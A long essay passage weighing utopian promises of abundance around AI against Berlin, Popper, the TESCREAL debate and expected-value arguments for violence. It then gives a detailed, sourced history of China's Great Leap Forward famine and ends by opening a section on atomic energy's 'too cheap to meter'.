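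If Berlin is right, a society that fully satisfies every value is impossible even in theory, so the sacrifices made for it achieve nothing. He wrote that the idealists eventually "forget the omelette, and just go on breaking eggs". He also blamed the belief in such a society for the horrors of his century more than greed, fear or the love of power. Berlin admitted that he wasn't a historian, but his point about conflicting values doesn't depend on this sweeping historical claim.

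The conflict between liberty and equality is a stronger objection to the promise of utopia than to the promise of abundance. Hip operations can become cheap without anyone reconciling the two values. But the values conflict again when people have to decide who should own the robots that perform the operations, and more wealth alone would not settle that question.

### What a larger benefit does to a guess

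In a talk published as Edge's *A History of Violence* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that ideology might be the biggest cause of large-scale violence, because some ideologies promise a world that is "infinitely good for infinitely long". By that reasoning, the end outweighs any amount of violence, and anyone who learns about this perfect world and opposes it anyway seems "arbitrarily evil".

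Few promises are infinite, but a very large one can have a similar effect. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes an example from a book by Olle Häggström, the mathematician who later criticised Bostrom's surgery analogy. In the example, the CIA tells the American president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. The president considers killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

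Germany has about 84 million people. Suppose the attack would certainly stop the lunatic and harm nobody outside the country. The expected number of lives saved is then the number that would be lost in an extinction, multiplied by one in a million.

| Lives that extinction would cost | Expected lives saved by the attack | Is that more than 84 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 8,000 | No |
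| 8 trillion | 8 million | No |
| 8 quadrillion | 8 billion | Yes, by about 95 to 1 |

Each row multiplies the stakes by a thousand. The evidence about the lunatic stays the same, but by the last row the calculation favors killing a whole country. The attack would seem worthwhile even if the lunatic's chance of success were only one in 95 million, which no intelligence service could distinguish from zero. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom imagined a population, all alive at once, more than ten million times larger than the 8 quadrillion used here.

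The result is also easy to reverse. A nuclear attack on Germany might start a war that ended humanity. If the president puts the chance of that at two in a million, the attack does more expected harm than good, and the net harm grows with the size of the future. The calculation can therefore support or oppose violence depending on the latest guess about a tiny probability, and people who already want to attack can usually find a guess that justifies it.

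Comparing expected values can't settle whether to attack if the possible future is infinitely good. Attacking and not attacking each leave some chance of that future, so both have infinite expected value. Someone could break the tie by choosing whichever makes that future more likely, but the 84 million deaths would then have no effect on the choice, because subtracting a finite harm from an infinite total leaves it unchanged. Pinker's warning about harm is therefore correct, even though infinite value alone doesn't favor violence.

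His claim that opponents look evil holds only if supporters assume that those opponents secretly agree with them about the facts. If 8 quadrillion lives are at stake, a critic who lowers the chance of that future by one in a million does as much expected harm as someone who kills 8 billion people. But most critics of a grand plan think that it won't work, or that it endangers the future its supporters want. Berlin noticed the same failure to recognize sincere disagreement in people who think that only "the stupid and malevolent" could resist them.

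An infinite end does not always lead people to violence. Popper recalled that Christians had burned people alive with the kind intention of saving souls from hell. Most people who believe in an eternal heaven today would be horrified by the idea, although they still expect an infinite reward. They accept that other people have rights, and their laws would stop them from burning anyone.

### Ways to stop the sum

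One remedy is to limit how much any future can be worth. If no future counted for more than 8 trillion lives, a one-in-a-million chance of saving it would never be worth more than 8 million lives, and the president would not attack Germany. But it is hard to defend choosing 8 trillion over 8 quadrillion. A limit also helps only when the probability is tiny. With a limit of 8 trillion, the president would still attack if the lunatic's chance of success were above about one in 95,000.

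Another response is to distrust guesses, especially those that come with enormous promises. If every thousandfold increase in the promised benefit made the promise a thousand times less believable, the expected number of lives saved would stay at 8,000 however large the promise became. This is a sensible way to treat a company that announces its product will be worth a thousand times more than anyone thought. It fits Häggström's lunatic less well, because his chance of success doesn't depend on how many descendants humanity might have. In that case, the president should be suspicious of the one-in-a-million figure and of the assurance that the attack would work.

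We can reach the correct answer about Germany by appealing to rights, without any of these numbers. If people have a right not to be killed for someone else's benefit, the president may not kill 84 million of them, whatever the result of the calculation. Many philosophers who believe in rights would allow exceptions to prevent a certain and much greater disaster, but one chance in a million isn't close to certain.

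Rights are harder to apply to AI development because developers don't plan to kill anyone, but they do expose people to a risk of death. A right never to be exposed to any such risk would rule out driving and most medicine, so people have to decide how much risk is too much, which again requires weighing numbers. Even a 1 per cent risk that a launch kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, nearly as many as in Häggström's example.

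Popper proposed the stricter rule that nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness, or sacrifice one generation for later ones, however many of them would benefit. This rule is incompatible with the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, but it would also count against a pause of several decades, which might protect later generations but would mean that people alive now die without the new medicine. It would count against building AI quickly too, if that meant gambling with the lives of healthy people so that the sick might be cured.

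### Torres and Gebru on the AI industry

Torres promoted longtermism for about ten years before deciding it was dangerous. Longtermism is the view that our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, coined the word TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their members variously hope to enhance humans, settle space, create superintelligence, reason better or do as much good as possible.

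Gebru and Torres set out the criticism in a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the motive for building AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's prejudices survive among AGI's builders, who harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. In Tribune's *The curious sci fi beliefs of the AI tech elite* (2025), Torres adds that transhumanists hope a superintelligence will re-engineer humanity, and that they call the creation of utopia "paradise engineering".

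Torres applied the argument about ends and means to the industry most directly in Salon (2023), asking what a company would refuse to do if it expected its work to lead to a world of astronomical value. Torres cites lawsuits over the books and pictures that AI companies used without permission, and workers in poor countries who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for sorting through horrific material. Torres also quotes Altman's promise of "abundance at a scale that is difficult to imagine" as the kind of prize that makes such harms seem worth accepting.

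These are real harms, but they are weak evidence that utopian beliefs caused them. Clothing companies, which have no utopian aims, also pay very low wages in poor countries. In the same article, the futurist Monika Bielskyte disagrees with Torres. She accepts that some are true believers but suspects that many of the richest men in technology use grand visions as a smokescreen for making money. If she is right, the industry's problem is long-standing greed more than utopian belief, though the visions may still help it escape criticism.

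Bielskyte objects to utopias for a different reason. She says that disabled and queer people hardly ever appear in them, and that readers should ask why. That question is also useful for promises about AI, because even a promise to cure every disease can overlook people. Some deaf people, for example, don't regard deafness as a disease and would want a say in whether anyone tried to abolish it.

Torres's most alarming examples come from people who want to stop AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing it, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later wrote that enough people should survive to keep open a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres also quotes leaked minutes of a 2022 workshop on AI safety at which someone suggested killing AI researchers, though Torres admits it isn't clear how serious the participants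 were.

These examples support Pinker's arithmetic, but they are little evidence about the companies that want to build AI quickly. They also show that the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can affect people's reasoning in the same way as the prospect of a large enough paradise. But Yudkowsky has a simpler argument than Häggström's president. He thinks building superintelligence under present conditions would probably cause extinction, so he can defend harsh measures on behalf of people alive today, without appealing to trillions of future people.

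### Replies to the criticism

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan agrees that the label TESCREAL describes something real, and compares it to the assumptions that American Republicans and Democrats share, such as that citizens should elect their leaders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen also share assumptions, including that AI will largely determine the future, but Yudkowsky wants to halt it and Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who accepts one of the seven views as a believer in all of them.

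Brennan also objects that Torres mistakes thought experiments for policies. Philosophers use horrible examples to find where a principle fails, and when a principle implies that tiny probabilities of enormous benefits should decide everything, most of them treat that as a problem to solve. In practice, large funders with longtermist sympathies divide their money between present and future people. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs even for people who would give away their salaries. Brennan suggests that anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right, which is a good reason to rule out genocide in advance.

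Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy outside the classroom, and that the danger comes from this. The best-known case is Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Brennan says, correctly, that the movement universally condemned him and that every large movement includes people who do evil things, but the condemnation came too late to help his customers.

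*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) offers a more conciliatory reply by distinguishing the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. People can agree that AI should be safe while disagreeing about what that involves, as they do about justice. On this view, Torres and Gebru criticise one conception, which gives AGI a special place in human history. Someone can reject that conception and still want engineers to make sure a surgical robot doesn't kill its patients.

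Giving up a great good harms people too. Torres has called for people to slow or halt technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies if they did. For most of history, only about half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96 per cent now. The babies whom a new incubator would have saved are as real as the workers who earned $1.32 an hour, although nobody can yet identify them. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, without explaining how to enforce it except by threatening force.

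### Which parts fit AI projects

AI companies have no blueprint in Popper's sense. Altman doesn't say how people should live once they have superintelligence, and Andreessen leaves that to markets. Customers can refuse a company's products, investors can withdraw their money, and governments can regulate it. A company also can't imprison its critics. Torres received anonymous threats, some seemingly from supporters of these movements, but Brennan replies that critics of almost anything receive threats online.

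Superintelligence differs from products such as chatbots, though, because nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, a point Häggström made in his complaint about consent. A superintelligence could also supply the missing blueprint. If its makers asked it to arrange the best possible world and it had the power to do so, a company that had never planned a society might create a planned society by accident, with no competitors to offer an alternative.

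Popper's objection about testing applies similarly. Engineers can test a braking system because they know what brakes are for. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing Torres and Gebru's paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes AGI as a system with undefined applications, which makes it hard to know what a complete test would include. Developers test many of the separate things it might do, but they can't safely test what happens when a superintelligence is running much of the world.

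The belief that history has a fixed direction, which Popper called "historicism", fits even better. He blamed it for making planners indifferent to suffering, which they saw as part of an inevitable process. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same pattern in two essays that present AGI as the next stage in a long sequence of human ages. But particular companies decided to build AGI, and particular investors paid for it. When AGI seems inevitable, opposing it looks like opposing progress, and nobody has to take responsibility for the decision to build it. The behaviour of rivals may make it reasonable to predict that AGI will be built, but this is still a prediction about people's choices.

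Arguments from infinite or astronomical value are a much smaller part of the public case for AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder as a longtermist argument, one that justifies sacrifices now for a greater tomorrow. But the deaths he had in mind were from car crashes, pandemics and accidents in war, which all kill people today, so people can want to prevent them without believing in a future utopia.

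### Reform in small steps

Popper proposed instead that reformers fight "concrete evils", such as poverty and disease, by direct means. A government can fight poverty by guaranteeing a minimum income, and disease by building hospitals. People agree much more easily about these evils than about the ideal society, because they have experienced the evils. Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, see what happened and then adjust it. He called this piecemeal social engineering.

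An AI project on these lines might put a surgical robot in one hospital, compare its patients with those of human surgeons, and withdraw it if its patients did worse. Much of the AI already used in medicine could spread this way. Building a superintelligence in the hope that it will cure everything is far less direct, and Popper would probably have distrusted it, even though disease is the kind of evil he wanted people to fight.

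In *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, Cornelissen (2014) argues that Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian reform is hard to maintain. Popper held that science can test facts but not decisions. For example, a trial can show that a robot works, but not whether the money would be better spent on schools. To call the choice of aims rational, Popper needs a broader idea of reason than his theory of knowledge can support. Otherwise, piecemeal reformers choose their ends as arbitrarily as utopians do and are only more careful about the means.

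Popper himself had trouble telling piecemeal projects from utopian ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he still regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political books. Collectivising Soviet farms led to some 10 million deaths. The outside world didn't yet know the full extent, but Popper's mistake suggests that a utopian project may not look like one while it is happening.

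Reformers also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them, and if a superintelligence killed everyone at launch, nobody would be left to correct the error. Small steps can also go wrong less visibly. Each hospital might have good reason to replace its surgeons with AI, each bank its analysts and each ministry its officials, until people had given up most of their influence without ever deciding to. Popper's method works very well for introducing surgical robots, but someone still has to monitor the combined effect of all the small steps.

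### Keeping good futures within reach

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed "viatopia" as a middle ground between pursuing a finished utopia and fixing problems one at a time. Viatopia is a state of society from which people can reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would face little existential risk, keep many options open, let people with different moral views flourish and make its biggest decisions after careful reflection. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't yet know what career she wants can prepare by staying healthy, getting an education and avoiding anything she can't undo.

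A developer with this aim would pay special attention to irreversible decisions. It wouldn't give an AI system permanent control over a government, or let whoever reached superintelligence first claim most of the resources in space. A health service that adopted surgical robots might keep training some human surgeons, at considerable expense, so that it could return to human surgery later.

One difficulty with viatopia is that keeping options open has drawbacks, and a terminally ill patient may think society has already reflected enough. The goal is also vague enough for people with opposite plans to claim it. One government might say that only strict surveillance can keep existential risk low, while another says that surveillance closes off every future worth having. Berlin would have expected this disagreement, because security and freedom are among the values that conflict.

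But viatopia avoids one of the mistakes Berlin warned about, since it doesn't assume that anybody knows the final answer. In a passage quoted by Philosophy Break, Berlin describes children who obtain the freedom and wealth their grandparents longed for, only to face new problems created by those gains. If that pattern continues, being able to change course will matter more to a society than having perfected the solution to its grandparents' problems.

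### Why described utopias put people off

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects to finished utopias on more practical grounds, because hardly anyone likes the sound of them. In a 2021 essay he observed that they tend to seem dull because nothing is left to struggle for, homogeneous because everyone appears to live the same way, and alien because the parts of life that readers know and love are missing.

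An AI company that took this seriously would describe specific improvements to the present world, which people could accept or refuse, instead of describing a finished world. Patients might have cheap hip operations, for instance, and otherwise live much as they do now. Bielskyte's "protopia" framework goes further, calling for the future to be designed with the people most at risk of harm, who would have leading roles instead of being consulted through a token representative.

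A poor reception doesn't prove that a future would be bad. A medieval farmer might have found modern Stockholm alien, godless and dull, but still valued its dental care. A more appealing vision can also be a worse one, since a company can make almost anything sound attractive by leaving out the details. Amodei was right to want his picture of the future to be concrete, because a promise of "human flourishing" is too vague for readers to dispute. Even so, if most people dislike a future when it is described plainly, its supporters have a reason to consult them before building it.

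### Optimism about dangerous technology

The physicist Michael Nielsen began to doubt in the late 2010s whether he should work on AI, or perhaps on science at all. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a better understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to do both good and harm. He fears that somebody will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a few ordinary people to do catastrophic damage, such as an easily made pandemic. Superintelligence could lead to that discovery much sooner.

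Nielsen's argument challenges companies that rely entirely on alignment. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be extremely dangerous if it obeyed a doomsday cult. He thinks the most important factor is how much power a system gives its users or itself. A developer who agreed would ask what the worst possible customer could do with a new model, and might keep some abilities from the public even if the model always followed instructions. The order of inventions would also matter. For example, the world is much safer if a good missile shield is developed before many countries have long-range missiles rather than afterwards.

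Nielsen is still somewhat optimistic. People have coped with dangerous inventions surprisingly well so far, and he says that without the prospect of superintelligence he would probably leave the problem to future generations. He takes some comfort from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "For progress there is no cure" and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence. This approach is much less exciting than utopia, but it doesn't require anyone to know the outcome in advance.

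Sceptics reply that nobody has produced a recipe for ruin or explained in detail how a superintelligence would find one. Nielsen accepts that this is a reasonable request but sees obstacles to meeting it. If people can describe a path to disaster today, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and those who think of one are wisely reluctant to publish it. He suspects that the disagreement comes partly from training, because physicists and chemists have seen how much power ordinary matter can hide, while economists have studied other things.

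These obstacles are real, but they mean that the enormous harm Nielsen fears, which nobody can describe, is as hard to test as an enormous benefit. By multiplying such a harm by a guessed probability, people could justify permanent surveillance of every laboratory in the world as easily as Häggström's president justified bombing Germany. Nielsen's concern is most persuasive where the evidence is most specific, as it is for engineered diseases. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, and can withhold that help without deciding what the future should look like.

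## The Great Leap Forward and the famine that followed

In 1958, Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to turn China into an industrial and communist society within a few years. It ended in the deadliest famine on record, and it is the clearest case of a government acting as if a promised abundance had already arrived. It is hard to say how much of the disaster came from the promise, because the government also controlled the food supply and punished people who disagreed with it.

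### The surplus that leaders expected

In November 1957 Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. Grain would feed the new industry's workers and earn foreign currency for machinery, so farmers had to produce more with fewer people. Leaders expected collective farming to achieve this. An, Li and Yang (2001) point out in *China's Great Leap* that harvests had grown while farms were being collectivised in the mid-1950s, which looked like proof that it would work. In 1958 officials merged the existing cooperatives into about 26,500 "people's communes", each containing thousands of households.

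According to *China's Great Leap Famine* (Schmalzer, 2019), the communes were supposed to give everyone a high standard of living and end the divisions between town and country within a few years. Propagandists promised "ten thousand years of happiness" after "three years of struggle", and Mao said that "communism is eating for free". Marx had expected distribution according to need only after wealth became abundant, but the communes began serving free meals on the basis of reported harvests that mostly did not exist.

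In August 1958 Mao visited a county that claimed a huge harvest and asked what it would do with the surplus grain, according to Liu and Wen, in *Revisiting the Causes of China's Great Leap Famine after 50 Years*. Bernstein (1984), in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*, quotes the plan of another county, in Henan province, that expected ten times the previous year's harvest. Under the plan, the state's share would double, everyone's rations would rise, the reserves would be filled, and nearly three quarters of the grain would still be left over.

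### How false reports travelled upward

Officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how these claims grew. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare, ten times the average for all grain the year before. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare. All 22 provinces in the paper's table for 1958 exaggerated their total output. Jilin overstated its output by 13 per cent, while Sichuan reported twice what it had grown and Shandong about four times.

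Officials had good reason to report false figures. Mao promoted enthusiasts and criticised or removed cautious leaders, including the head of Henan. Because superiors compared each place with its neighbours, an honest figure looked like failure or even sabotage. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) links provincial leaders' career incentives to the large differences in how much grain their provinces handed over.

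Little outside the hierarchy could correct the reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so prices couldn't rise to signal a shortage. Newspapers printed the claims of record harvests, and local officials staged the inspection tours. The director of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

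Leaders knew that officials exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958 a vice-premier sent Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes for the national harvest and guaranteed at least 375 million. The estimate already allowed for false reporting, but the real figure was about 200 million. Applying the same correction to every province's figure would not have worked, because some provinces exaggerated far more than others. A check in 1959 lowered the official figure to 250 million, which was still a quarter too high.

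Officials who had exaggerated a harvest also couldn't admit that the grain didn't exist without exposing their lie. An and colleagues cite Guangshan county in Henan, where officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes and set a levy of 75,500 tonnes. The levy was less than a third of the reported harvest but 85 per cent of the actual harvest of 88,392 tonnes. When peasants couldn't deliver it all, officials accused them of hiding grain and launched a brutal campaign to find it.

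### From paper grain to hunger

The table combines Bernstein's figures for what leaders believed, An and colleagues' figures for grain, and Fan and colleagues' estimates of deaths. Harvests and procurement are in millions of tonnes. Procurement is the grain the state took as tax or bought at prices it set.

| Year | Harvest leaders believed in | Actual harvest | Procurement | Grain left per rural person | Excess deaths |
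|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | About 185 | 195 | 46 | 273 kg | – |
| 1958 | 375 | 200 | 52 | 268 kg | About 1 million |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 | 64 | 193 kg | 4.1 million |
| 1960 | 185–250 | 143 | 47 | 182 kg | 10.1 million |
| 1961 | About 160 | 148 | 37 | 209 kg | 2.1 million |

In 1959 the state took 18 million tonnes more grain than in 1957, although the harvest was 25 million tonnes smaller. Its total take was 38 per cent of the actual harvest, but only 24 per cent of the larger harvest that leaders believed in. The table leaves out the grain that the state sold back to villages, which was not enough to prevent mass starvation.

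In 1958 leaders also moved about 41 million workers, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, out of farming. Some went to the cities and others made iron and steel in the countryside, often in backyard furnaces whose output, according to *Consequences of the Great Leap* (1987), was largely useless. Some of that year's crop rotted in the fields because nobody was there to harvest it. Mao, worried about having too much grain, proposed planting less of it to rest the land, and the area sown with grain fell by 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959.

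By the end of 1958, about 90 per cent of the rural population had joined communal canteens, many of which served unlimited free food at first. Liu and Wen cite an estimate by the economist Xue Muqiao that rural people ate 17.5 million tonnes too much in the first year, about 11 per cent of their supply. In some places they finished six months' grain in three months.

The government also exported grain. Net exports reached a record 4.2 million tonnes in 1959 and were still about 2.7 million in 1960, the worst year of the famine. The 1959 exports alone would have provided 23 million people with the full 1960 rural ration for a year, and could have kept far more alive as a supplement. Public granaries held another 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

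Systematic relief began only in 1961. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders concealed the famine and stopped refugees from leaving, and Mao did not learn of it until late October 1960. The head of state, Liu Shaoqi, understood its scale only after a long visit to his home province in spring 1961. The government then imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in a year, cut grain procurement and sent millions of workers back to their villages.

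### Why the harvest fell

Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward* (2005), attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to the policies of moving resources out of farming and taking too much grain from peasants. Their 2001 working paper with Mark An explains the method. They used provincial records from the 1950s to the 1970s to estimate how output varied with land, labour, machinery, fertiliser, weather and participation in canteens. They also included the grain left to peasants from the previous two harvests, because hungry people can't plant or harvest as much. They then multiplied each estimated effect by how much that factor had changed between 1957 and 1960.

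For food, they estimated that 10 per cent less grain left to peasants lowered output by about 4 per cent. By 1960 their measure of food had fallen by about 26 per cent. The study uses logarithms, so the effect on output was

0.406 × ln(0.74) ≈ −0.12

Output in the provinces studied fell by about 21 per cent in total (0.234 in logarithms). Hunger among farm workers accounts for about half of this drop.

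| Factor | Share of the fall in output, 1957–60 |
|---|---|
| Procurement, through hunger among farm workers | 51.7% |
| Land, labour and other resources moved out of farming | 28.6% |
| Canteens and other radical programmes | 17.5% |
| Weather | 16.2% |
| More fertiliser and irrigation | −15.8% |

These shares add up to 98 per cent, although the working paper gives the total explained by its factors as 91 per cent. The first two total about 80 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in the published article, so the exact division depends a good deal on the version of the calculation.

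The working paper also blames procurement too much. Between 1957 and 1959, the grain left in the countryside fell by 43 million tonnes, 25 million because the harvest was smaller and 18 million because procurement rose. Some of the hunger was therefore caused by whatever damaged the 1959 harvest, including the weather. But a government that knew about the bad harvest could have taken less grain, as it had after earlier floods.

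The Chinese government long blamed the famine on "three years of natural calamities". Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, considers the role of weather unsettled. Several weather stations recorded exceptional droughts or floods, but these were hardly enough to explain why harvests fell so much more in some regions than in others.

### Why so many people starved

The 61 per cent figure refers to lost grain, not deaths, and a poor harvest does not have to kill millions. Lin and Yang stress this distinction in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine* (1998), blaming the famine on both the food shortage and a rationing system that guaranteed grain to city residents and left farmers whatever remained. In Anhui province, according to Ó Gráda, the urban death rate rose by 260 per cent during the famine, while the rural rate rose almost eightfold.

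Chang and Wen (1997), in *Communal Dining and the Chinese Famine of 1958-1961*, mainly blame the communal canteens. People were already starving in some areas in the winter of 1958, after a good harvest and before the worst grain procurement. In Sichuan the death rate more than doubled that year, even though grain per rural person rose from 212 to 236 kg. Liu and Wen add that the famine ended in 1961 as the canteens closed, when rural grain per person was at its lowest on their measure. But relief also arrived that year, so we can't tell from the timing whether the closures or the relief ended the famine.

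In *Communal dining system and the puzzle of the Great Leap Famine*, Liu, Wen and Wei (2014) tested the idea on 25 provinces from 1958 to 1962. Because famine might itself change how a province ran its canteens, they predicted the strictness of the canteen system from two earlier facts, rural population density and how quickly peasants had joined cooperatives between 1954 and 1956. They found that canteens were the most important cause of the famine. However, provinces that collectivised quickly may also have handed over more grain, in which case the effects of procurement would be wrongly attributed to canteens. In an earlier study, James Kung and Justin Lin found no such effect of canteens on deaths and argued that most canteens rationed food from the start.

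Liu and colleagues also define the canteen system broadly, to include the confiscation of each family's grain and the loss of private plots and household production. Free meals may explain the waste of 1958, but by 1960 the more serious harm was that hungry families had no food of their own and no legal way to grow any. Although the free meals came from the vision of communism, taking families' grain required force.

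Another explanation tries to account for why deaths were often highest in provinces that normally grew the most grain per person. As Fan and colleagues summarise it, Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared argued in 2015 that the countryside as a whole had enough food to avoid a severe famine, but that inflexible procurement left it in the wrong places. Suppose two provinces have equal populations, and each needs 75 units of grain to avoid starvation. The state bases its demands on a normal year and doesn't change them when both harvests fall by a fifth.

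| | Productive province | Less productive province |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Fixed procurement | 90 | 10 |
| Left in a normal year | 110 | 110 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 160 | 96 |
| Left after the same procurement | 70 | 86 |

The productive province starves although it still grows far more grain than the other. Together they have 156 units left and need 150, so moving a few units between them would prevent the famine.

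Fan and colleagues object that procurement had been more flexible before. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, Beijing cut the province's procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent it grain. Procurement generally followed the harvest in every year they examined from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They conclude that Beijing didn't respond in those two years because it didn't know.

Nobody can look up what Mao knew in 1959, so researchers inferred what each level of government knew from how it used the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages. Using data from 1954 to 1966 and four measures of the famine's severity, the researchers found that by 1959 officials in worse-hit provinces were selling back more grain. That year, Beijing took more grain from provinces whose harvests had fallen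 further, and it began to take less from the worse-hit provinces only in 1961.

This is good evidence that provincial officials knew about the famine before Beijing acted on it. It is weaker evidence that Beijing was ignorant, because leaders who knew but put industry first would have moved the grain similarly. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao had helped flooded provinces before, had strong political reasons to keep peasants alive and eventually reversed his policies. But helping Hubei in 1954 hadn't required him to admit that his main policy was failing. A few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they falsely reported that they had.

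### How many people died

Ó Gráda puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million deaths. The journalist Yang Jisheng and the historian Frank Dikötter, who both worked in Chinese archives, reached higher estimates of 36 million and at least 45 million, as the South China Morning Post's *45 million died in Mao's Great Leap Forward* reported. James C. Scott, reviewing both authors in the London Review of Books article *Tombstone*, thought Dikötter's figure was about 10 million above most experts' but "not preposterous".

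Estimates of the death toll vary widely because researchers have to estimate all the deaths in those years and subtract the number they would have expected without a famine. Official death rates rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. Taking 1957 as normal and assuming a population of 650 million, Bernstein calculated about 15 million excess deaths. The true figure could be higher, because officials may have failed to register many deaths, especially in the chaos of the famine. It could also be lower if the normal death rate was above the one recorded for 1957.

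With a population that size, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate of famine deaths by 650,000 a year, or more than 3 million between 1958 and 1962. Dikötter assumed a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda finds this implausible because less than a decade earlier the rate had been about 25. Dikötter also started from another scholar's estimate of 32.5 million and raised it because archive reports showed more deaths than local histories did.

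Some victims died from violence rather than starvation. According to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*, party officials beat people to death for supposedly hoarding grain or trying to escape to the cities. Dikötter estimated that beatings and torture killed at least 2.5 million people. Ó Gráda calls that number a weakly supported guess, though he finds the evidence of terror compelling.

### How much was due to the vision

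*China's Agricultural Crisis and Famine of 1959–1961* (Yang, 2008), a survey of the research, attributes the collapse of the harvest mainly to failures of central planning. Planning can't be the whole explanation, because the state had controlled the grain trade since 1953 without causing a famine on this scale. There was also no such famine in the later 1960s, when peasants still had to belong to communes and Mao's politics were even more radical. The belief in an enormous surplus was unique to the Leap, and without it leaders would have had little reason to plant less grain or export so much of it.

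But a government can cause a famine without believing in plenty. In the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed millions, Stalin deliberately took as much grain as he could and treated peasants who held it back as enemies. *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016) traces both disasters to forced industrialisation at the expense of the countryside. Bernstein thinks excessive procurement contributed to both, but that Chinese leaders took too much because they misjudged how much grain there was. China's extreme poverty made such mistakes more dangerous. Ó Gráda expects the same policies would have killed far fewer people in a country twice as rich.

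The events of 1959 are the best guide to dividing the blame. By that spring Mao was having doubts. He said Stalin had "drained the pond to catch the fish" and that China had "the same illness". At a party conference in Lushan that summer, he suggested restoring limits on procurement. Then the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap and its false reports in a letter to him. Mao dismissed Peng and started a campaign against "rightists", much as Popper had predicted planners would treat their critics. The proposed limits were dropped, and frightened officials went back to reporting large harvests.

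Fan and colleagues estimate that 17 million people died, about 12 million of them in 1960 and 1961. Many of those 12 million might have died whatever the government did, since the 1959 harvest was already damaged. But the government would surely have saved millions if it had cut procurement that autumn, stopped exports and opened its granaries. The vision of abundance explains how the crisis began much better than why the government let it continue.

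An and colleagues' simulation of the Leap fits this account, as a planner's false hope is enough to cause a crisis. The planner expects collective farming to raise productivity by 40 per cent, but productivity falls by 5 per cent. Even if the planner learns the truth after one year and reverses course, output falls further in the second year because the farm workers are weak from hunger. Waiting another year makes the collapse deeper and longer.

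The evidence points to a combination of utopian vision and coercion as the cause of the famine. Leaders used up a surplus before anyone had measured it, the peasants who suffered for the mistake could neither refuse nor leave, and officials who told the truth risked their careers. Ó Gráda accuses Mao of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from deliberately starving people. Mao caused much of that ignorance himself by punishing officials who brought him bad news. Any comparison with AI has to look for these conditions as well as for the promise of abundance.

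## Other promises of abundance and how far they compare with AI

Within a few years of the Great Leap Forward, people in other countries made promises of abundance, with very different results. An American official predicted almost free electricity, the Soviet Communist Party set a date for communism, and plant breeders tried to prevent famine in Asia and Latin America. Supporters and critics of the AI industry can each find a case that suits them, so it helps to consider several together.

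### Electricity too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected famines to end, and people to live far longer once they understood why they age. Amodei and Altman now expect much the same from AI, and Altman reused the phrase "too cheap to meter" in 2025 to describe intelligence.

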